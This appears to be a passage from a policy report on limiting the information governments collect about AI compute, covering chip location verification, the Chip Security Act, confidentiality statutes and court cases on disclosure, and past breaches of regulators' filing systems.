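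Heim and colleagues would leave more of the records with cloud providers. They separate record keeping from reporting, so a provider could retain selected, high-level information about each customer's usage and hand over only what the law required. Airlines, telecommunications companies and banks already keep records under comparable rules. A regulator would receive reports on customers who looked suspicious and could request records about others if it gave a reason. A break-in at one provider would expose only that provider's records.

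But providers have their own interests, and one may hesitate to report a customer that spends $100 million a year. Some of the largest also have close partnerships with AI developers, and others train models themselves. Heim and colleagues say an AI company should not escape the rules by treating its use of its own data centres as internal. Each request for information also reveals to the provider whom the government is interested in. Banks may not warn a customer that they have reported it as suspicious, and a compute regime would need a similar ban.

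An independent auditor could read the records and give the regulator only a verdict. This works well where a leak of the records would do more harm than a leak of the verdict, as with a site's defences. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using auditors to confirm that exporters carried out their customer checks properly. The bureau has no accreditation system for such auditors, so this option would take time to set up. An auditor with 30 clients could also become as attractive a target as the regulator unless it read the records on its clients' premises and took no copies.

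Avellar and Grunewald's inspection procedure would create such a target. Before a visit, the company would upload its serial numbers and a facility layout or rack map to the auditor or to an online platform run by the bureau. Inspectors could instead read the layout on arrival. They would have less time to prepare, but there would be no archive of floor plans for a saboteur to steal.

Under the November 2026 rule, which The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) also summarises, customers' ownership details pass through commercial suppliers. If the 40-customer data centre bought servers from three suppliers and each asked for full details, the suppliers would hold 120 customer files between them, and some would also sell servers to the customers' rivals.

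Information about customers may pass through several companies before any official sees it. An advisory on Mondaq, written before the rule, recommends that even operators that only house their tenants' servers know who owns and uses the chips, and for what purposes. A tenant may rent capacity to others, so its customers' details could pass from tenant to operator to supplier. An auditor could shorten this chain by certifying to every supplier that listed-country customers do not exceed the threshold. In their comments on the rule, companies could ask the bureau to accept such certificates.

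For the sample form, it would probably be best for the operator to keep the customer and chip records, an auditor to examine the site's defences, and the regulator to hold the short answers and whatever it obtained in its own investigations. This would slow investigations somewhat, since an official investigating a customer across five providers would have to make five requests.

### Checking a chip's location without its address

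To enforce export controls, an official needs to know that a chip is not in a forbidden country, and there is a way to check this that is too crude to reveal a street address. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message. The chip's reply proves its identity with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second. For a round trip of 1 millisecond:

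greatest distance = (300,000 km/s × 0.001 s) ÷ 2 = 150 km

The chip could be anywhere within a circle of about 70,000 square kilometres. A circle that size around a server in Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia but is far from China. An official could rule out smuggling to China without learning which of the three countries the chip was in, let alone which building.

The answer still has to be precise enough for the decision. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the example of Gdansk, Poland, which is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. A chip that replies to a server in Gdansk within 1 millisecond could still be in Russia. To rule that out, the round trip would have to take less than about 0.67 milliseconds.

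The 150-kilometre limit assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, which nobody can beat. Light travels at only about 200,000 kilometres per second in fibre-optic cable, and assuming that speed would shrink the limit to 100 kilometres. But a smuggler with a radio link could beat the cable speed and make a chip seem closer than it was. Under the vacuum assumption, many chips that haven't been smuggled will fail the test, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS expects this to happen often, perhaps more than half the time. A slow reply is therefore no evidence of smuggling, and a regulator should try a nearer server before demanding documents.

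Satellite positioning can locate a device to within a few metres, so it would reveal far more than timing checks, and it would be easier to fool. IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake GPS signals for about $200. Timing checks can exclude distant places without pinpointing the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a test in which the measured times ruled out nine of 11 false data centre locations and accepted the true one.

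Even the server does not need to learn the distance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a device contact the server without identifying itself, work out its own position and then issue a verifiable statement that it is "in an allowable area". Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems confirm that they are still together. This would expose a server removed from its group, but a smuggler who moved the whole group could go unnoticed.

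Timing checks have weaknesses that choosing a different speed cannot fix. Avellar and Grunewald note that the checks cannot track a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and that an attacker who controls a landmark server can falsify its measurements. An attacker who extracted a chip's secret key could answer the checks from another location. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute says Nvidia's key is on the chip and difficult to remove, although a determined attacker with highly specialised tools might still try.

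Nvidia is about to hold more of this information. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect sites after delivery, but has not disclosed the penalties for refusing.

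Nvidia's software collects more than location. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, citing The Register, lists power use, temperature, hardware condition, system configuration and network delay, all of which go to Nvidia's servers. Power and temperature readings could show when a customer's chips went from idle to full load, and so roughly when a large training run began. Customers may want this monitoring to keep their chips running well, but an export audit requires only the chip's identity and the delay measurements. Nvidia could keep those two items in a separate file for the government.

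### The Chip Security Act

A pending US bill, the Chip Security Act, would legally require checks of this kind. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill, though the administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

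Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports from unnamed sources that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the measure in the final defence bill in early December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century.

The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Requiring reports only when chipmakers suspect diversion could keep most location records out of government files, provided the department did not also demand routine copies.

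How much the government learns would depend on the mechanism it chose. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable mechanisms, including on-site audits, timing checks and periodic certificates from US companies that kept secure control of their chips. An auditor sees inside the building, while a timing check shows roughly how far away a chip is. A certificate reveals almost nothing, but the government has to rely on the company's word.

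Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the chip companies' trade association called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia's decision to impose its own tracking software weakens the trade association's objection, at least for data centres connected to the internet.

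The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the act to the Clipper chip, a failed US government scheme of the 1990s to encrypt telephone calls so that officials could unlock them. Supporters reply that the act does not require remote control, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that nothing in the act may be construed as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This clause addresses the fear of remote shutdown, but any software that answers messages from outside can contain flaws. On-site audits would avoid this risk for data centres kept offline, but operators would have to let inspectors in.

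Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. Depending on the design, those checks could create a running record of which chips were in use and when, which is far more information than an official needs to detect smuggling.

### What a narrow form can miss

Officials have good reason to want more than the narrowed form would give them, because a developer could split a training run across cloud providers. Suppose it bought 25 million H100-hours from each of three providers. Each could truthfully report that its share was too small to reach 10^26 FLOP, which takes at least 28 million chip-hours at 16-bit precision. But at 40 per cent utilisation, the combined 75 million hours would provide about 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP. Splitting the run would make it slower and harder to manage, but a developer determined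 to avoid safety tests might accept that.

Egan and Heim propose that providers cooperate with one another and with the government, and they recommend guidance on how providers can share information without breaking competition law. Such sharing could show each provider who its rivals' largest customers were, unless the providers used cryptography to add up their totals without revealing them. It would be simpler for providers to tell the regulator about every customer above, say, 5 million chip-hours. The regulator would then learn about this developer, but also about many customers who had done nothing of interest. Regulators should probably require these reports only if they have evidence that developers are splitting runs.

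Narrow answers are also easier to fake. US prosecutors allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro hid smuggling to China by showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. A longer form makes lying harder because more figures have to agree, which is the best argument for keeping some questions that seem redundant, such as power use.

Avellar and Grunewald recount that the International Atomic Energy Agency failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it had relied on routine inspections of individual facilities. The agency then began using a wider range of information about each country's capabilities. Compute regulators could likewise use electricity records and satellite images as well as company filings. Such outside evidence is better than a longer questionnaire for finding a site that an operator hasn't reported.

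Some outside checks reveal very little about a company's work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip already smuggled to China would be hard to produce in time, and inspectors who received a chip would learn nothing about what it had been computing. However, their version relies on a central registry of chips and owners, the kind of large archive that minimisation is meant to avoid. Exporters could instead keep the serial numbers and draw the sample themselves under an auditor's supervision, though this would make chips harder to trace after a resale.

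Follow-up powers are the usual answer to missing detail, but they work only if the records still exist and something prompts an official to ask. Companies would therefore have to keep records for a fixed period. Regulators also need to examine some reports at random, because a competent liar gives them no cause for suspicion. If an operator files a false "no" every month for a year and the regulator examines one report in ten, the chance of selecting at least one false report is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72 per cent. If examiners detect the lie only half the time, the chance of catching the operator falls to 46 per cent. Each follow-up request should name the decision it is for and the records that decision requires, because an official who can ask for anything can recreate the over-broad form one question at a time.

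Follow-up and random checks don't help with a danger that nobody has thought to ask about. Better algorithms may let developers build risky models with far less than 10^26 FLOP, or the risk may come from running models at a huge scale after training. Officials learn about such changes partly by looking at data before they know what decision it will inform. Egan and Heim want the government to reassess its compute threshold periodically in consultation with industry, and the same review could cover every question on the form. To explore a possible new risk, a regulator could survey a sample of providers once, ask for totals rather than customer names, and delete the replies after a set date. It could also let each permanent question expire after two years unless officials could identify decisions that depended on the answers.

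## Legal limits on using and releasing compute reports

Officials who are entitled to read a compute report can still misuse it, however short it is. Purpose limitation bars officials from using data collected for one purpose for another. For example, a tax inspector could not use a customer list that a company had supplied for an export licence. Ordinary secrecy rules do not prevent such misuse because they only restrict disclosure, and an official can use a company's filings to decide whom to harass without disclosing them.

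A complete confidentiality provision specifies:

- the protected data, including whatever a reader could calculate from it and any copies that companies keep
- the permitted uses, such as deciding export licences and inspecting data centres
- the permitted recipients, who should be under the same limits as the office that collected the data
- the exceptions, with who may invoke them, on what grounds and after what notice to the company
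- the penalties for officials and contractors who leak or misuse the data
- the remedy for a company harmed, such as a court order to stop a release or payment afterwards

Existing laws leave several of these out, most often the permitted uses and the remedy.

### Six laws compared

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the quarterly reports described in Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024) under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but never required them. Section 705(d) of the act, printed in the U.S. Code's *§ 4555. Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, protects any information that the company supplying it asks to keep confidential, even if the company does not prove that disclosure would hurt it. Before starting an inquiry, officials must define its scope and purpose and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data. These are sensible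 limits on collection, but nothing in the section stops officials from later using the answers for another purpose.

The reports required by the November 2026 rule come under a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its confidentiality clause, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, covers licence applications, required reports and evidence from investigations, whether or not anyone asks for secrecy. This automatic protection is useful because a chip supplier files the monthly report, but much of it describes the customer. Under section 705(d), only whoever furnishes the information can request secrecy, so the customer would have to rely on the supplier to ask. The 2018 clause covers only what the government obtains, so it does not protect the ownership records that exporters collect and keep in their own files.

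A third federal law, the Trade Secrets Act, applies across the government. The U.S. Code's *§ 1905. Disclosure of confidential information generally* makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to reveal business secrets in any way "not authorized by law". It covers a company's operations and confidential statistics, so it would apply to most compute reports. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant was a federal officer or employee, according to the Department of Justice's *1665. Protection Of Government Property*. The act extends to a few other groups but not to contractors in general, so an outside auditor could probably leak a report without breaking the law. Prosecutions are also rare. TRAC's *Sec. 1905. Disclosure of confidential information generally*, which draws on federal prosecution records, showed two in fiscal year 2026 as of August. This may be because few officials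 leak or because leaks are hard to trace.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the act to respect the confidentiality of business information, trade secrets and source code (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*). It took effect together with the rules on general-purpose models, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal*, so it has covered developers' notifications from the start. Authorities must also secure the data they collect and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for (Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*). This comes closer to purpose limitation than anything in the American laws, though an authority could define a purpose as broad as "enforcing the AI Act".

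California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect the confidentiality of safety reports submitted by developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The reports cover dangerous incidents and the risks of models that developers use internally, not chips or customers, but these laws are the nearest American examples of confidentiality rules written for AI companies. California must limit access to the internal-use reports to staff with "a specific need to know", according to the copy of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) instead limits access to staff "authorized to know", a test that a manager could meet by authorising a whole department. Before passing a report on, California's officials "shall strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas New York's "may consider" them.

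New York's disclosure protection may also not cover reports the state requires later. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, and lets the state add reporting requirements by regulation. But its exemption from the state's records law covers only incident reports and assessments of internal-use risk. If New York later required chip counts, developers would have to rely on the records law's general exemption for trade secrets and data whose release would cause substantial competitive injury.

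| Law | Protected data | Limit on official use | Recipients and exceptions | Penalty for a leak | Company's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705(d) | Anything the supplier of the information or the President wants confidential | Purpose defined before collection, none afterwards | Release if the President finds that secrecy harms national defence | Up to $10,000, a year in prison or both | None stated |
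| Export Control Reform Act | Licence files, required reports, evidence | None | Congress and its auditors; enforcement agencies; other agencies case by case; the public if the Secretary of Commerce finds release in the national interest | None in the clause | None; ordinary court review excluded |
| Trade Secrets Act | Trade secrets, operations, confidential statistics, finances | None | Any disclosure that another law authorises | Fine, up to a year in prison, loss of job | None stated |
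| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Business secrets, source code | Deletion when the purpose is served | Foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements; EU exceptions for whistleblowing and press freedom | Left to other law | Left to other law |
| California SB 53 | Incident, internal-risk and employee reports | None | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | None in the reporting section | None in the reporting section |
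| New York RAISE Act | Incident and internal-risk reports | None | Any government body | None stated | None; the act creates no right to sue |

### Freedom of information and trade secrets

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, many courts treated commercial information as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

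The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country received from SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food, and the department refused to say. A district court ordered release because the evidence showed that disclosure was likely to cause some commercial harm, but not substantial harm. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts that the department declined to appeal and a grocers' trade association intervened to keep the data private. The association lost in the appeals court but won in the Supreme Court. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) reports the justices' holding that information is confidential at least when its owner "customarily and actually" treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Justia's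 *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) notes that the government had long given shops that assurance to persuade them to join the programme.

A cloud provider could meet this test for its customer list without estimating what a leak would cost, but it would fail the test for any figure it had already published. If its chief executive announced a figure of 100,000 chips at a launch event, the provider could no longer claim that number was confidential, though it could still protect the dates on which customers used the chips. The Court left open whether a company needs an assurance of privacy, so a regulator should give one in writing on the form.

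The case also shows that protection is fragile when an agency has to defend it. Shop owners kept their information secret only because someone else was willing to pay for two appeals, and a small cloud provider may not have anyone to do that.

### When disclosure becomes a taking

The US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets. Monsanto, a chemical company, had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get permission to sell its pesticides. The company objected when Congress let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

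The Court first held that trade secrets count as property if state law treats them as such. It then asked whether Monsanto could reasonably have expected secrecy when it handed over each batch of data. The answer depended on the law at the time:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | Promise in force | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
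| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Explicit guarantee for designated trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | The law openly allowed disclosure and use | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell. Even for the middle period, the Court would not stop the disclosure, so Monsanto had to claim payment afterwards.

The wording of a confidentiality exception therefore affects whether a company can get compensation, as well as whether its compute reports stay secret. A company that files under the Export Control Reform Act knows that the Secretary of Commerce may release its data in the national interest, so it will struggle to argue that a release upset a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. It would have a better case if it had filed under an unqualified promise of confidentiality that Congress later repealed, but only for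 reports filed before the repeal.

The government might not win every such case. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) concerned a rule that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange. Permission to export advanced chips is probably more like permission to sell pesticides than permission to sell raisins. A rule that made every domestic data centre report its customers would be harder to defend as a fair exchange.

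### Four requests for the same report

Suppose an American cloud company rents out 20,000 chips in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security holds monthly reports on the shipments and, from an earlier inquiry, a list of the company's customers. The Export Control Reform Act's confidentiality clause covers both. A journalist, a member of Congress, a tax investigator and a rival's lawyer now want these records.

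The journalist will almost certainly get nothing, because the Freedom of Information Act also exempts anything that a separate statute requires an agency to withhold. The bureau would not need the *Argus Leader* test. The EU's law on access to documents is slightly more open. It protects commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, so a journalist could at least argue that the public needed to know.

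The member of Congress will succeed if they chair a relevant committee or are its most senior minority member, because the bureau must give the committee the file if either requests it. The clause forbids members to disclose confidential material unless the full committee finds that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. This ban would do little to stop a determined member, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debates and hearings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court held that this protection covered him. A senator who named the cloud company's customers at a televised hearing would risk little more than discipline from the Senate.

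The tax investigator will probably succeed too. The clause lets the bureau share licensing or enforcement information case by case with agencies that do not enforce export controls, and sets no limit on what those agencies do with it. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* interpreted the predecessor statute's secrecy clause similarly, as a ban on disclosure to the public but not to other agencies. Export investigators can't get tax records as easily, because the 2018 clause lets officials disclose tax return information only as tax law allows.

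Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act is less clear about whether agencies may share information with each other. A clause that Congress added in 1953 and repealed in 1992 expressly barred officials from disclosing certain price-control data to "another Federal agency". The surviving text has no such clause, which suggests that agencies may share. But a company could argue that a ban on information being "disclosed" covers every recipient. Other laws are explicit. The US statute that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, reprinted in OpenJurist's *22 USC 6744*, requires disclosure of companies' secrets to other federal agencies to enforce "any other law".

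The rival's lawyer has the most promising route because they can avoid the bureau. Suppose the rival sues the cloud company for locking up the region's supply of chips. The bureau would resist handing over its file, but the rival can demand the cloud company's own copies, which the clause does not cover. A judge would probably order the company to produce whatever was relevant and allow only the lawyers and their experts to see it. The chemical weapons rules use comparable safeguards. According to CustomsMobile, which republishes trade regulations, hearings are normally closed and the parties may ask the judge to restrict access to business secrets. Orders restricting access work fairly well, but a lawyer who remembers a customer list may still be influenced by it when advising the rival on its next deal.

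Congress has closed this gap before, for census reports. In *St. Regis Paper v. United States* (1961), a company refused to give the Federal Trade Commission its file copies of reports it had sent to the Census Bureau. The Supreme Court held that the census secrecy law protected only the government's copies. Congress amended the law the following year, and now nobody can use a company's copy of its census report in a lawsuit or administrative proceeding without the company's consent. Census law also forbids officials from using the reports for anything but statistics.

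A compute statute could copy the census rule's protection for retained reports, but copying the whole rule would not make sense, because a regulator has to be able to use a false report to punish the company that filed it. The statute could instead allow reports to be used in cases about compute rules and a short list of serious crimes, and bar their use in tax cases and private lawsuits. A rival suing the company could still demand ordinary business records that existed before the report, so the company could not hide evidence by filing it with the government.

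### The national interest and changes of government

The Secretary of Commerce can lift the export clause's confidentiality protection by finding that release is in the national interest. The clause does not define that interest, require written reasons or give the company time to object. The Department of Justice concluded that, under the earlier statute, the President could direct the Secretary to make such a finding, and noted that a President had already done so.

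Officials who publish a company's confidential information do not violate the Trade Secrets Act if a law authorises the disclosure, even if the motive is political. For example, if a cloud company's founder financed the losing candidate in a presidential election, the new President could order the release of the company's customer list. The Secretary could sign a finding that the public deserves to know who uses American chips abroad, and the officials who published the list would be safe from the Act if a law authorised its release.

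The company would struggle to stop a release. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but can challenge a release under the general law on reviewing agency decisions. Congress has exempted export control from that law. The company could still try to show that the release violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded the Secretary's powers, but either would be much harder than showing that the Secretary had no good reason for it.

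A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify companies before releasing confidential business data in response to a records request. But a President can revoke the order, and it may not apply to a release that nobody requested.

A new government can also end a reporting rule abruptly, as President Trump did by revoking Executive Order 14110. The government can keep the reports companies have already filed, since none of the American laws in the table requires officials to delete them. A government that considers compute regulation a mistake could therefore be left with years of reports that no longer serve a purpose.

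Newer drafting is somewhat tighter. According to CustomsMobile, a US statute on investment in sensitive foreign technology lets the responsible Secretary share filings with American agencies or allied governments only as far as national security requires. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, adds that every permitted disclosure needs suitable confidentiality or classification protections. However, the list of permitted disclosures still ends with information that the Secretary finds it in the national security interest to disclose.

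No statute can bind a future Congress, but a better exception would make abuse slower and easier to see. It could require the Secretary to explain in a signed statement why the disclosure is needed and why a less revealing one would not be enough, and to give the company ten working days to challenge the disclosure in court. In an emergency, such as an imminent attack, the Secretary could release the necessary facts at once and explain afterwards.

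### The case against strong secrecy

Suppose the bureau licenses ten data centres that turn out to serve Chinese military contractors. Under the export clause, the applications, decisions and evidence would be secret, and only the Secretary responsible for the failure could release them. Reporters could not find out whether the companies had deceived the bureau or the bureau had failed to check them.

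Information about arms exports gets less protection, though it is hardly less sensitive. The eCFR's *§ 120.21 Disclosure of information* describes a similar national-interest test for arms licence files, but the underlying statute makes the destination countries and the types and quantities of licensed weapons public unless the President finds that release would harm the national interest. Compute regulators would need a good reason to withhold as much as they do about chips.

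Companies can also use secrecy to resist the regulator. *Secrecy Without Oversight* (Gauci, 2025) argues that Article 78 of the AI Act lets AI companies obstruct scrutiny by asserting trade secrets with little evidence, while authorities may ask only for data that is "strictly necessary". Gauci says the Act fails to distinguish publishing a secret from showing it to a regulator in confidence. He contrasts this with a 2025 judgment of the EU's highest court, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a credit-scoring firm had refused to explain an automated decision. The judges held that an authority or court, not the firm, decides whether a trade secret outweighs the right to an explanation.

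Gauci is right that the distinction matters, but he overstates what Article 78 gives companies. It mainly governs how officials treat information they have obtained, and does not give companies a right to refuse requests for information. The Commission can fine a developer of a general-purpose model for failing to supply documents it has requested. Delay is the more realistic danger, because a developer that disputes whether each item is strictly necessary could finish a training run before the argument ends. Gauci proposes that companies that do not justify a secrecy claim within 30 days should have to show the material to the authority in a secure setting. For compute reports, it would be better for the regulator to read the report immediately and argue with the developer later about who else may see it.

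Companies also have an incentive to mark everything secret, since section 705(d) protects any information for which they request confidentiality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) requires people who comment on its rules to mark the confidential passages, cite the legal authority for withholding them and supply a public version. The same requirements could apply to compute reports, which would make excessive claims of secrecy more work.

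Whistleblowers can expose what official secrecy hides, but the law protects them unevenly. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage AI risks from retaliation for reporting concerns internally or to regulators, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel. New York's final law has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Federal law fills part of the gap. Since 2016, people have been immune from liability under trade secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. A data centre engineer could therefore tell the bureau that a customer's declared owner was a front.

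Officials who want to expose their own agency have fewer options. Federal whistleblower law does not protect public disclosures that a statute specifically prohibits, and the export clause may well be such a prohibition. An official could take the ten bad licences to the agency's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, an independent body that handles whistleblower cases, but would risk dismissal for taking them to a newspaper. That is a reasonable compromise as long as those offices are independent. A compute statute could also protect disclosures to the relevant congressional committees, including their minority members, so that whistleblowers have another place to report if the President replaces the inspector general.

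Regular reports to the legislature depend less on individual courage. From January 2027, California's emergency office must send lawmakers an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming anyone, and PolicyRisk says the state's attorney general must publish a similar summary of employees' reports. New York's first report is due a year later. Both states require their offices to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security, and a broad reading of that rule could leave little in the reports. Because there are only a handful of large developers, it may also be easy to work out which one was involved in an incident even if the report doesn't name it. A confidential annex would let a few committee members see the details. It should cover the regulator's performance, including how many licences it granted, how often it inspected and how many reports turned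 out to be false.

Expiry would deal with secrets that have outlived their reason. None of the six laws sets a date after which a company's data becomes public. A compute regime could choose different periods for different fields, for example:

- chip shipments, two years after the supplier publishes its results for the period
- training dates and total FLOP, two years after the model's release
- customer names, ten years, with a possible extension if disclosure would still harm the customer
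- protections around model weights, never while any part of them remains in use

These periods are illustrative. Before releasing any field, a regulator should check what it would reveal in combination with the others. A company could apply for an extension but would have to explain what harm release would cause. If it did not apply, the information would be released by default when the period ended.

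Expiry conflicts with deletion, which Article 78 requires and which also protects companies from data theft. Once an authority deletes a file, historians and auditors cannot learn whether it acted on a warning. The regulator could resolve most of this conflict by keeping company data separate from records of its own decisions. It would delete the customer list when the licensing case closed, but keep a record of who granted the licence, when, and what they had checked. In the case of the ten data centres, that record would show whether anyone had looked.

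## Receiving and storing reports securely

Whether a hacker can steal compute reports depends on how companies send them to the regulator, where the regulator stores them and how soon someone notices an intruder. A confidentiality law can punish an official who leaks a report, but it will not deter a foreign hacker from copying the whole archive. Three US regulators have described how attackers reached information that companies had filed in confidence.

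### Three break-ins

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs EDGAR, the system through which listed companies file their accounts. In 2016 attackers exploited a software defect in the component that lets companies submit test filings, and read filings that were not yet public. Clayton (2017), then the SEC's chairman, told Congress that the intruders may have traded on what they read. In 2019 the SEC accused a group of hackers and traders of trading on stolen filings before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016, and of making at least $4.1 million.

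Technical staff fixed the defect in 2016, but Clayton learned of the intrusion only in August 2017, through an enforcement investigation. The attackers had reached real data through the system for test filings. A compute regulator could avoid this by giving companies made-up figures to use in tests and deleting all test filings each night.

The second break-in exposed descriptions of how sites defend themselves, the most sensitive kind of data in a compute archive. Chemical plants used an online tool to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal civilian networks, what dangerous chemicals they held and how they guarded them. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* dates the intrusion to 23–26 January 2024. The attacker got into a device that staff used to log in remotely and installed a web shell, a hidden program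 that accepts commands over the internet. The tool's files included the location of security features, the types of alarms and fences, and personal details of 506,191 people whom CISA had vetted for terrorist links.

CISA found the intruder within days, apparently with outside help. CISA says publicly that it identified the activity itself, but its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, credited a vendor in a notice to Congress. The notice is attached to a letter from Senator Grassley (2025), who complained that CISA had left many of his questions unanswered. On 19 January, four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in the same type of device. It says it rapidly complied with its own order.

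CISA found no evidence that the attacker took any data, but the notice says the "antiquated" tool recorded too little activity to rule out theft with much confidence. CISA had encrypted the personal data but kept copies of the keys in the same environment. According to the notice, the system's design would have hidden the keys from the intruder. That may be true, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on it. CISA had stopped vetting people in July 2023, when the chemical-security programme lapsed, but six months later it still had their records on a system connected to the internet.

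The third case lasted much longer. On 11 February 2025 Microsoft told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that a service account, a type of account software uses for routine work, was behaving oddly. The account had an administrator's powers over staff mailboxes. The OCC disabled it the next day (OCC 2025). By then hackers had been spying on more than 100 email accounts for over a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). S&P Global Market Intelligence dates the start to May 2023, about 21 months before Microsoft's warning.

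The OCC acknowledged in April that the emails contained "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition. It already had a secure website and a file-transfer system for such material. Banks had evidently emailed some of it anyway, because the OCC offered them lists of the email domains involved to help them work out what they had sent. Since people may email reports even when a secure channel is available, a compute regulator should block report files from its email system and delete any that arrive.

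Attackers have also broken into export-control agencies. The attack on Canada's export permit portal is the closest parallel to a theft of compute reports. In 2006, hackers working through Chinese servers broke into the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which replaced hundreds of computers and restricted its staff's internet use for more than a month. Attackers can also get in through contractors. American Banker's *OCC falls victim to major cybersecurity breach* mentions a separate intrusion at the US Treasury through a vendor's remote-support service.

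### From the company to the archive

A server maker that has to report its exports can find a link to the filing instructions on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website, which warns that the instructions may change. A fraudster could exploit that warning by emailing the company a fake new upload address. The company should therefore use the address it already has, and the regulator should confirm any change by a second route, such as a letter.

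**Checking both parties.** Passwords offer little protection because a fake website can collect an officer's password and use it on the real site. A hardware security key is safer. The website sends the key a random number, and the key signs it together with the website's address, using a secret that never leaves the device. If the officer is on a fake site, the signature contains the wrong address and the real site rejects it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for federal agencies, calls such logins "phishing-resistant". The regulator must also confirm that the officer works for the company, for example by calling the company's published phone number when the officer registers, and ask the company each year whether any registered officers have left.

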